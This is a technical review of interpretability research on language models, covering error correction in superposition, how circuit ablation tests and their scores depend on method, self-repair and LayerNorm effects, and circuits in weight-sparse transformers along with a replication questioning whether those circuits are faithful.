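Plateaus fit the claim that a network computing in superposition must correct interference, but they could have other causes. A model that gives the same answer to many slightly different inputs would have plateaus with or without superposition. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore tests a narrower prediction. Error correction should suppress noise but preserve real features, so a model should respond more strongly to a change along one feature than to an equally large change along a mixture of two.

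They took the last-token activations of 30 short prompts at layer 2 and rotated each activation a towards a chosen direction d without changing its length:

a(α) = cos(α) · a + sin(α) · ‖a‖ · d,

where d has length 1 and is perpendicular to a. Keeping the length fixed separates the effect of direction from that of size. For each angle α, they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the residual stream had moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over the 30 prompts. The plateau breaks at the angle where this distance crosses a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half of the smaller of the two maximum responses, so that both directions could reach it.

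They then rotated the activations towards mixtures cos(φ)·d₁ + sin(φ)·d₂ of two perpendicular directions and fitted the breaking angles to

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

Here α₁ and α₂ are the breaking angles for the two directions alone, and α is the breaking angle for the mixture. The exponent p is unrelated to the keep fraction. If p = 2, the curve is an ellipse, and the mixture breaks the plateau as easily as the pure directions, after adjusting for their different sensitivities. If p is larger, the curve bulges outward because a mixture needs a larger angle before the model responds.

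An exponent of 2 would not be enough for error correction in superposition. The response would then depend on a quadratic function, which can single out at most as many independent directions as the stream has dimensions, and superposition involves more features than that.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried three kinds of direction that might be features. Contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO directions come from a search for the changes with the largest effect on later layers. The third kind comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into many rarely active parts. The controls were random directions, average differences between unrelated prompts, and principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. They obtained these exponents in Gemma-2-9B:

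| Direction | Mean p | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.97 |

The result for contrastive directions held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. It also held when the layers, threshold, text source or response measure changed. Rotating the contrastive directions towards random ones steadily lowered the exponent from about 2.4 to 2.0. Differences between unrelated prompts are the most demanding control because they share everything with contrastive directions except a common concept.

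The effect is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, the formula implies that an even mixture breaks the plateau when sin α is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as for either direction alone. At p = 2.3, sin α is only 4.6% larger. It would be 12% larger at p = 3 and 41% larger if each feature had a completely independent threshold.

The true exponent may be higher, because the candidate directions probably match the model's features imperfectly. To check this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a toy network that removes noise from 4 to 16 times as many features as it has neurons. The exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the network's known features, and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The values for language models are therefore compatible with stronger error correction but don't establish it. The toy network has only two layers and an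 unusual activation function.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim offer other explanations. Plateaus might reflect a general robustness that the model learned, unrelated to correcting interference. Natural activations might also lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the stream, and later layers might push small deviations back onto it. The model would then correct errors without having features that are fixed directions. In preliminary searches for directions with the highest exponents, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high exponent does not identify a feature. The controls do show that the models treat some meaningful directions differently from generic ones.

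### From small errors to large deletions

These experiments change one activation and leave all later layers in place. A circuit test changes the residual stream at many layers and removes many of the components that would correct the damage, so a model that tolerates small errors may not tolerate having most of its components deleted.

Deletions are also large when measured as angles. If a circuit's outputs make up 95% of the stream's mean square and are perpendicular to everything else, deleting the rest turns the stream by 13°. If the circuit's share is only 5%, the same deletion turns it by 77°. If two thirds of the deleted part was the same for every prompt, restoring that portion as a fixed average reduces the 77° to 34°. This may be one reason why circuits keep working more often under mean ablation than under zero ablation. In Finlayson and colleagues' measurements, sensitivity to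 further rotation peaked at about 90° from a natural activation, so a rotation of 77° comes close to the region where models magnify changes.

In Shinkle and Heimersheim's freezing experiment, holding the MLP outputs at an average removed the plateaus completely. Freezing them this way is close to a mean ablation, so a circuit made up mainly of attention heads, with constants in place of the MLPs, would probably lack the full model's protection against errors. It might also need less protection, since deleting the other components removes the interference they caused.

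## Ablation experiments on circuits in trained language models

Researchers test a circuit by deleting large parts of the model outside it, and many circuits pass. The strength of this evidence depends on what replaces the deleted parts, how scores are averaged across prompts, and whether the remaining parts change their behaviour in response to the deletion.

### Circuits that recover most of the behaviour

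In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested circuits for four tasks in three models. For arithmetic prompts such as "10 + 50 =", they estimated how much each connection in Llama-3.1-8B contributed to the right answer, averaged the estimates over many prompts, and kept the top 5%. They set all other connections to their values on a second prompt with a different answer. On new prompts, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.92.

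The arithmetic circuit's success depended on which 5% of connections it kept. The same circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. A circuit found for entity binding scored 0.60 on that task and 0.12 on arithmetic.

Hanna and colleagues needed even fewer connections, and Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Together these results are good evidence that a small share of a model's connections carries most of the information that separates the right answer from a specific wrong one. In a large model, that share can still be many connections. Llama-3.1-8B has on the order of a million connections between components, so 5% is about 50,000.

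### How the score depends on the test

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Miller and colleagues that standard circuit scores can be fragile. In re-tests of three published circuits in 2024, small differences in method produced large changes in the results.

Wang and colleagues described the indirect-object circuit as a set of heads joined by particular connections, but they obtained the 87% by ablating whole heads. This keeps every connection between two circuit heads, including those missing from their description. When the re-test instead ablated all connections outside the circuit, the average score rose to almost 150%. The circuit as described therefore favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

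The score also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. When real prompts were scored separately, some scored over 10,000%, and few were close to 100%.

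The result even depends on how many prompts a mean ablation averages over. Averaging over about four prompts reproduced the 87%, and larger samples gave higher scores. This is probably because an average over a few prompts still favours particular wrong names, while an average over many carries little information about any name.

Whether a circuit passes an ablation test can depend on the type of replacement. A circuit in Pythia 2.8B could identify which of three sports a famous athlete plays when the values of the connections outside it were replaced with averages. Its accuracy fell to zero when the replacement values came from a prompt about another athlete. The averages favored none of the sports, but the values from the other prompt pushed the model toward a specific wrong one.

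These scores don't all measure the same thing, because the ablation partly defines the task. Averages over sentences with the same template preserve the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select the name. Under zero ablation, the circuit also has to supply that information. A search that uses one kind of ablation can therefore score poorly when evaluated with another. In tiny transformers compiled from known programs, three search methods performed poorly against reference circuits defined by zero ablation. They recovered the reference circuits perfectly once the searches and the references used the same ablation and unit of analysis.

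Li and Janson's optimal ablation uses constants fitted to help the circuit, so a circuit that still fails probably lacks information about the prompt. Under zero ablation, the failure might instead come from the zeros. However, success with fitted constants is weaker evidence, because the fitting itself helps the circuit.

### The worst inputs

Averages over prompts can also hide complete failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such failures in three tasks. For each task, they ran the circuit on all million combinations of 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts. They used KL divergence to measure the difference between the circuit's and the full model's probability distributions over next tokens, with 0 meaning the distributions are identical.

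| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring (next parameter in a code comment) | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than (end year of an event) | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the model is certain of a word, a divergence of 5.15 (in natural logarithms) means the circuit gives that word a probability of 0.6%. At 14.64, the probability is about one in two million.

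Many of the worst indirect-object prompts mentioned a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst cases shared one replacement prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit predicted "file" although the actual prompt did not contain it, so these failures came at least partly from the replacement prompt. The greater-than circuit did better, and even in its ten worst cases its most likely answer was the same as the model's.

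The indirect-object figures and the 87% come from different tests, which may explain why they seem to conflict. The logit difference compares only two names, while the divergence covers the whole vocabulary. A circuit can therefore produce the right logit difference between "Mary" and "John" and still give most of the probability to other words. The replacement prompts here could also mention a different object and place, which makes the background more misleading than in the original test.

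A sample can't rule out rare failures that it doesn't contain, but it can put an upper bound on how common failures are. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that in a sample of 1,282 independent cases, the 96th percentile of divergence is, with 95% confidence, at least as high as the true 95th percentile. This doesn't bound the divergence in the worst 5% of cases.

### Scores above 1

A score far above 1 is also a failure, because a circuit that copied the model exactly would score 1. Hanna and Mueller (2024) give an example in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. They studied sentence openings with two readings, such as "After the politician signed the bill". If the next token is a comma, the politician signed the bill, but if it is "was", the bill is the subject of a new clause. Their circuits consisted of sparse-autoencoder features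 in Pythia-70M, and they measured the difference between the probabilities of the two continuations.

The circuit for this sentence type had 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48, so it moved the preference about three and a half times as far from the baseline as the full model did. A circuit with 155 features for another type ("The guitarist knew the song") had a faithfulness of only 0.20. Hanna and Mueller think both scores indicate that important features are missing. A faithfulness close to 1 required many hundreds of features.

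Leaving out features that oppose the model's preference could raise a circuit's score. Suppose that some features push toward the comma with a total strength of 5 and others push toward "was" with a strength of 3, for a net preference of 2. A circuit that keeps only the first group has a preference of 5 and scores 2.5. Hanna and Mueller found features for both readings active at once, but they don't show that missing opposing features caused the 3.48. A small difference between the intact model and the baseline also inflates the score, and so can a LayerNorm scale that shrinks when components are removed.

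Counterweights are easier to see in GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference on the indirect-object task. The last column gives these contributions after zero ablation of the three name-mover heads, which write most of the answer.

| Heads | Intact model | Without the name-movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | +2.52 | 0 |
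| 8 known backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| All heads | +2.31 | +2.07 |

In the intact model, the direct contributions of the name-movers and backups add up to 3.09, about a third more than the total for all heads. A circuit in which only these eleven heads contributed directly would exceed that total if their outputs and the final scale stayed the same. Replacing the other heads' outputs with their averages would preserve any opposition that is the same on every prompt, but not opposition that depends on which name is right.

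### Self-repair

The last column of the table also shows self-repair. The name-movers contributed 2.52, but removing them lowered the model's full logit difference, which includes the MLPs, only from 2.57 to 2.29. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues ablated entire layers on prompts about facts and found that later layers compensated, which they named the Hydra effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing later in the model responded to ablating the head, the logit would change by exactly that amount. Self-repair is the difference between this predicted change and the actual change. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is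 0.3.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated head, for many late attention heads in several model families. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. For a single head, it could restore almost none of the original contribution on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case the ablation improved the prediction.

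Part of the repair needs no response from other components. If S is the final LayerNorm scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it, a head whose output reaches only the final normalization changes the logit by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE,

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ablation lowers the scale by 2%, so that S/S′ is about 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, so a 2% change in scale has made up for more than half of the lost contribution.

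When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most, the scale fell in 91% of cases with values from other text, 99% with averages and 100% with zeros. Zero-ablating another late head could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been helping. This kind of repair multiplies all logits by the same factor, so it makes the model more confident without replacing any information or changing the order of its answers.

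Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They calculated the share for each token, set negative values to 0% and values over 100% to 100%, and then averaged. Without this capping, a few tokens with tiny direct effects would have dominated the result. But capping can create an apparent effect from noise. If the true share were −40% on half the tokens and +40% on the other half, the average would be zero, but the capped average would be 20%. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as an indication that the mechanism exists. They also describe it as a share of the total self-repair, which is a different quantity, so the 30% is a rough guide at best.

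Repair also occurs when removing a head stops later neurons from partly cancelling its effect. Suppose that a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and traced much of it to small sets of neurons. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer often made up for a tenth or more of one head's direct effect. The neurons involved varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

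A component that counteracts an attention head skews the results of two experiments in opposite directions. Deleting the head also reduces the component's output, so the damage looks too small. A circuit that keeps the head but omits the component scores too high.

The figures for GPT-2 small fit this account. Deleting the name-movers removed a contribution of 2.52. The known backups' contribution rose by 1.11, and that of the 133 other heads shifted by 1.17, from opposing the right name to favouring it. About half of the repair by heads therefore came from outside the known backups, though the table doesn't show how much of that half was anti-erasure.

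### Did rescaling create the backups?

LayerNorm could also explain the backup heads, since deleting the name-movers changes the scale at later layers. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, published in July 2026, tests this by measuring a head's "growth", first with normal scales and then with frozen ones. Growth is how much more ablating the head affects the output once the name-movers are gone.

With the scales frozen, the eight known backups kept 81% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to clearly below it. Freezing also made the backups easier to find. A randomly chosen backup grew more than a randomly chosen other head 98% of the time, compared with 94% with normal scales. Rescaling therefore contributed perhaps a fifth of the backups' growth but did not create the backups. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda, who measured the effect of the final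 scale on logits over ordinary text rather than the response of particular heads on one task.

The backups' response also affects the answer. When the experimenters removed the name-movers and held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The response grew steadily as they turned the name-movers down in steps, so it doesn't require deleting them completely.

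Rushing and Nanda doubt that models learned self-repair for its own sake. Ablation produces activations that may not occur on any real input, and repair could be a by-product. One explanation they consider is that several heads can do the same task, and the first to do it writes a signal that suppresses the later ones. In support of this, backup heads started copying names when given the residual stream that the name-movers normally receive. But heads that handle simple copying patterns don't seem to have such backups, which is evidence against the explanation.

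Self-repair affects a search for circuits more than a test of a finished one. A search that deletes one component at a time underestimates a name-mover, because its backups compensate for the loss, and may miss the backups, because they contribute little while the name-movers are working. Single ablations in the intact model ranked the backups only slightly better than chance. Testing a finished circuit on its own removes most of the components that could compensate for its weaknesses.

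A circuit can also answer correctly and still respond to damage differently from the full model. To measure this, *Conditional Co-Ablation* mean-ablates all heads outside a circuit, removes the name-movers, and compares the drop in the logit difference with the drop in the full model. The two drops differed by 0.47 for the circuit without backups and by 0.30 for the documented circuit. Adding eight heads chosen by growth to the circuit without backups reduced the gap to 0.24. A different choice of heads reduced it to 0.18, but deleting those heads had quite different effects from deleting the known backups, so a similar response to one deletion does not prove that the mechanism is the same.

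### Models without LayerNorm

Freezing the scales still requires a run of the intact model. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the prompt-dependent scale from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced each divisor with a constant, the average scale at that point, which made the normalization step linear. Replacing every divisor at once damaged the models irreparably, so they replaced one at a time and trained the model for a while after each replacement, with an extra penalty that kept the size of the residual stream similar across tokens.

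The table compares the results with models that had the same amount of additional training but kept LayerNorm. The losses are on held-out web text similar to the training data.

| Model | Loss with LayerNorm | Loss without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | +0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | +0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | +0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | +0.025 |

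A GPT-2 model can therefore predict text almost as well without LayerNorm's rescaling of each vector, but only with retrained weights. The original weights depended on the rescaling, since removing it in one step destroyed the model, so the experiment doesn't show that LayerNorm is unimportant to a circuit in the original GPT-2.

LayerNorm was still useful in some ways. Longer training did not close the gap, and the models without LayerNorm were overconfident. GPT-2 has a few neurons in its last MLP layer that regulate confidence by changing the final LayerNorm's scale. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three most important ones had no effect once that scale was constant. GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm failed badly on a few texts from a more varied collection. Its average loss on the collection was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although the median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. LayerNorm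 limits how large the logits can get by fixing the length of the last vector, so without it an unusual input can produce enormous logits for the wrong tokens.

Direct logit attribution estimates what a component adds to the logits by using the LayerNorm scale recorded from the intact model. In GPT-2 Small, this estimate differed from the effect of subtracting the component's output by 49% of the average effect. In the models without LayerNorm, the error was zero, because subtracting one component's output doesn't rescale the remaining contributions.

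Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation from one prompt with the activation from another. On 480 indirect-object prompts, its estimates were about as inaccurate without LayerNorm as with it, although researchers had suspected LayerNorm of causing many of the errors. Attention and the MLPs are also nonlinear, and they evidently cause most of the error. Removing LayerNorm therefore removes the coupling through a shared scale, but a circuit's components still interact in other ways.

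*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) extended the removal to a model the size of GPT-2 Small with simpler nonlinearities. It uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that gives many positions a weight of exactly zero. Replacing all 25 normalizations raised the loss by only 0.0087.

Somani then looked for circuits in this model by setting every connection outside them to zero. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. A circuit with 17 connections chose the right mark on 511 of 512 new prompts. It received no averages or scales from the rest of the network, so it is close to a standalone circuit in a densely trained language model. However, the test compared only two possible tokens, so half of the answers would be right by chance.

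The equivalent task with brackets gave very different results. Earlier small circuits made between one and nine errors on 256 new prompts, and the first circuit to get all its test prompts right needed 340 connections and all 144 attention heads. Both tasks require the model to detect an opening symbol and match its type. Whether a small circuit can work on its own therefore depends on how the model distributes the computation, even when the tasks are equally simple.

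The model also had other ways to close quotations. Before any further changes, it still answered 1,256 of 1,280 prompts correctly after the two attention heads selected for the quotation circuit were deleted. Somani then replaced these heads with fixed rules for where to attend and adjusted the weights that carry the selected information. The resulting circuit has three connections and one fixed-rule head. Somani confirmed with exact arithmetic that it answers all 1,280 prompts correctly, even if each number in the final vector changes by up to 0.01. Somani stresses that this circuit is a new construction, not the original model's mechanism.

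### Consistency and task-specificity

A circuit that is sufficient for a set of prompts can contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers and searched for one circuit. The circuit they found, again 5% of connections, scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the separate circuits. Of its connections, 15% appeared only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. The search had apparently joined two mechanisms, which could not be inferred from the high scores.

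A circuit can also fail on variants of the same task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of their four tasks, for example by changing the number of names or the sentence structure, and tested whether the circuits for pairs of variants worked on each other's prompts. Both circuits did in 43 of 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for naming the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth. Such a circuit may be sufficient for the prompts it was found on, but it isn't the model's general method for the task.

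Li and Subramani compared circuits made of whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) with circuits made of individual MLP neurons. Across six tasks and five models, they took the top 10% of units for each prompt as that prompt's circuit. They measured consistency as the share of each prompt's circuit made up of units that recurred in at least half of the prompts. To measure specificity, they deleted these recurring units and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting another task's circuit.

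| Units in the circuit | Median share that recurs across prompts | Extra damage from deleting the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Component circuits were thus much the same across prompts, but also across tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, except on the indirect-object task, but only a few neurons recurred across prompts. In a preliminary test on one model, circuits of sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like the neuron circuits.

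The circuit found also depends on how importance is scored. Two scoring methods produced component circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23 (the shared components divided by all components in either circuit). One of these methods produced circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. The broad contrast between components and neurons held with both methods.

These results are consistent with a circuit being a small, specialized part of a model that depends on general-purpose components. The indirect-object heads failed when Wang and colleagues removed the later MLPs, which may be among those components. A circuit that could run alone would have to include them, and would then look less specific to its task. But Li and Subramani deleted circuits from otherwise complete models, which tests whether a circuit is necessary but not whether it is sufficient.

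### Which kind of self-containment each design tests

The report began with four requirements: working on constants with frozen normalization, working on constants only, working standalone, and working standalone by the same computation. The experiments above relate to them as follows.

| Design | What the circuit receives from outside | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Values from a second prompt | Activations that vary with that prompt | The circuit decides the answer inside a running model; it meets none of the four requirements |
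| Averages or fitted constants | Fixed values | It works on constants only, provided that everything outside it is ablated |
| Scales frozen after deleting the name-movers | Almost the whole model, with recorded scales | An effect does not depend on rescaling; the circuit is never alone |
| Zeroed connections in a model without LayerNorm | Nothing | It works standalone, in a retrained model |
| The same deletion in the circuit and the full model | Averages in place of the other heads | It responds to damage as the model does, which is partial evidence for the same computation |
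| Deleting the circuit itself | Everything except the circuit | It is necessary, which is not a form of self-containment |

Wang and colleagues' 87% only partly belongs in the second row, because they left the MLPs running. The strongest sufficiency scores for large models are in the first row, and the only result in the fourth row is for a choice between two tokens in a small model. None of these experiments deletes everything outside the indirect-object circuit in one of Baroni and colleagues' GPT-2 models. In that experiment the scale could not change, so any remaining failure would have to come from missing inputs or from signals that the deleted parts had been cancelling.

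## Circuits extracted from transformers trained with sparse weights

Most of the circuits described so far came from ordinary dense models, in which nearly every weight is nonzero and a neuron can serve many tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make circuits easier to separate. They trained models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections to the rest of the network.

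### Keeping weights at zero during training

The models resemble GPT-2 and learn to predict Python code. After every update, the training procedure keeps the largest entries of each weight matrix and sets the others to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100% and falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The optimizer still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a weight can return if it becomes useful. The procedure treats biases and token embeddings the same way, so a model can be wider without having more nonzero weights.

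Two other design choices affect what a circuit needs from its surroundings. The models use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which would turn zeros in the residual stream into nonzero values. They also have a dense bigram table that adds a score for each possible next token based only on the current one, so the sparse weights don't have to store which token usually follows which.

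Gao and colleagues estimate that the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Barez and colleagues report that it is still difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their advantage, according to the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, is that their connections are certain to be few and free of interference weights. In the circuits for harder tasks, however, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several neurons that also served other functions.

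### Learning a mask for each task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code, and searched for the smallest circuit that performs each one. The circuits are made of nodes, which are much smaller than attention heads. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one number that a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

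Each node gets a learned score, and the circuit includes the node if the score is above zero. This cutoff has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot adjust the scores through it. The method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead, and trains the scores to minimize the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. The circuit keeps the same nodes for every prompt and position.

A removed node outputs its average over the pretraining data. These averages reveal less about the task than the same-template averages used for the indirect-object circuit, so this is a harder test. The search stops at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. Because the pruned models were often over- or underconfident, Gao and colleagues finish by fitting a multiplier and an offset to the logits. They say it is unclear whether this step is principled.

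Everything outside the circuit is constant in this test, and RMSNorm computes its scale from the pruned stream. The circuits therefore work with only constants from the rest of the network, though the fitted multiplier helps somewhat.

To compare circuit sizes, Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss, counted the edges in each circuit, and averaged over the tasks. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights predicted code better and had smaller circuits.

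The circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Deleting only a circuit's nodes severely damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task, so the rest of the model could not make up for the loss. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, backup heads largely do.

### The string-closing circuit

One of the tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues traced the whole circuit by hand, down to 12 nodes and 9 edges:

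1. Two neurons in the first MLP read the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of mark and so detects that a quotation begins. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key. The query at the last position is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the type from that position to the last one, where its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

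To check the claim that the query is constant, they held it fixed on all pretraining text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting the query to zero raised it by 0.000147.

The circuit has no components between the first MLP and layer 10, so skip connections must carry both signals across those layers. The circuit should still work if the signals are rescaled, although Gao and colleagues did not test this. A larger detector signal only focuses attention more sharply on the opening mark, and the answer depends on the sign of the type signal, which scaling doesn't change.

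A circuit for closing lists is more sensitive to the size of its signal. It closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all previous tokens, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. If the signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two in 80 tokens give 0.025, which could fall below the threshold.

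Gao and colleagues used this description to correctly predict errors in the unpruned model. The model closed long nested lists with a single bracket, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made it treat a flat list as nested. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Predicting new mistakes of the intact model is better evidence that the circuit and the model share a computation than a low task loss is, because the search for the circuit did not use those mistakes.

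To reduce the list circuit to its simplest form, Gao and colleagues had to amplify two of its signals by hand. The next attention layer normally amplifies one of them, but they had removed that layer as redundant. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition if used freely.

### The replication

In February 2026, Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments and questioned what the circuits mean. The post appeared on LessWrong, an online forum. Drori trained two-layer models on simple children's stories, three of them sparse and one dense, and pruned them for three tasks:

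- Choose "he" or "she" to match a name, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he".
- Choose "him" or "her" to match the earlier of two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him".
- End a sentence with a question mark or a period.

On both pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the punctuation task, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked easy to interpret. Drori usually got smaller circuits by replacing removed nodes with zero instead of their average values, and used zeros in all the later tests. The circuits in those tests therefore received no constants from the missing nodes, which makes them close to standalone circuits.

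Four tests suggested that they did not compute their answers as the full model does.

Drori changed the "he" or "she" task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No story continues this way, so the model had never learned the task. Pruning still found a circuit that gave the correct word a probability above 95% out of the whole vocabulary. It used about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. As with strong lottery tickets, pruning created a computation by choosing which nodes to keep. The mask can hold more than enough information to do this. In a model with 10,000 nodes, choosing 30 can encode about 290 bits, while specifying two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 takes fewer than 27.

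In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit that chooses between "he" and "she" includes value nodes from this head but none of its query or key nodes, so in the circuit the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because those value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Averaging evenly over seven tokens leaves a seventh of the name's signal, which can be enough if later normalization enlarges it.

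Some nodes behaved differently in the circuit than in the full model. One was negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another encoded the gender of the first name at the final position, but only after pruning. A third separated questions from statements in the circuit, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question.

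A pruned circuit can behave differently from the full model on new prompts. For the "him" or "her" task, Drori pruned on prompts with one male and one female name. A model can answer these prompts correctly either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The second rule is always wrong when both names have the same gender. The full model (width 3,072) answered 89% of the mixed prompts and 81% of the same-gender prompts correctly, so it must have relied mostly on the first rule. Of 100 pruning runs from different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

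Mixed prompts cannot distinguish the two rules, so a better set of prompts would have prevented that last failure, but not the others. Gao and colleagues had argued that mean ablation was unlikely to make circuits look too good, because unnatural activations should harm a circuit's performance much more often than they help it. This argument is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance, but a search tries many masks and keeps those where the unnatural activations happen to help.

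The replication shows that a small, readable circuit with a low loss isn't necessarily the model's own mechanism. It doesn't refute the string-closing circuit, because Drori studied smaller models and replaced pruned nodes with zeros. Drori suggests that replacing them with averages might have given more faithful circuits, though this would take about 100 nodes for the "he" or "she" task. Drori criticizes the pruning method, not sparse training.

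### How normalization helps a small circuit

Drori explains why so few nodes suffice in terms of the final LayerNorm. Pruning removes most of what the model writes to the residual stream, and Drori confirmed by measurement that the stream reaching that LayerNorm is smaller. The LayerNorm therefore scales up what remains.

Suppose the scale is 10 in the full model and 20 nodes each add 1 in the direction that favours "him" over "her". Dividing the total by 10 gives a logit difference of 2 and a loss of 0.13 for a choice between the two words. A circuit with only two of these nodes adds 2, which at the original scale gives a difference of 0.2 and a loss of 0.60, far above the target of 0.15. At that scale, the circuit would need 19 of the nodes to meet the target. But if pruning has reduced the scale to 1, two nodes give a difference of 2 again, and the loss is the same as with all 20 in the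 full model. The 48-fold enlargement calculated earlier for a randomly masked residual network is an extreme case of the same effect.

In this example, the circuit gives "him" the higher probability with either scale. The final LayerNorm turns a slight preference into a strong one, which matters because the search measures loss, not accuracy. The multiplier that Gao and colleagues fit to the logits can do the same.

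Drori tested the explanation by pruning with frozen normalization. As predicted, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger.

Freezing had mixed effects on generalization. In the model of width 3,072, circuits found with frozen scales did better on same-gender prompts than those found with normal scales. In a model of width 1,024, they did worse, which surprised Drori. The comparison is uncertain because all 100 runs in each condition shared one set of search settings, and some settings may have been unlucky.

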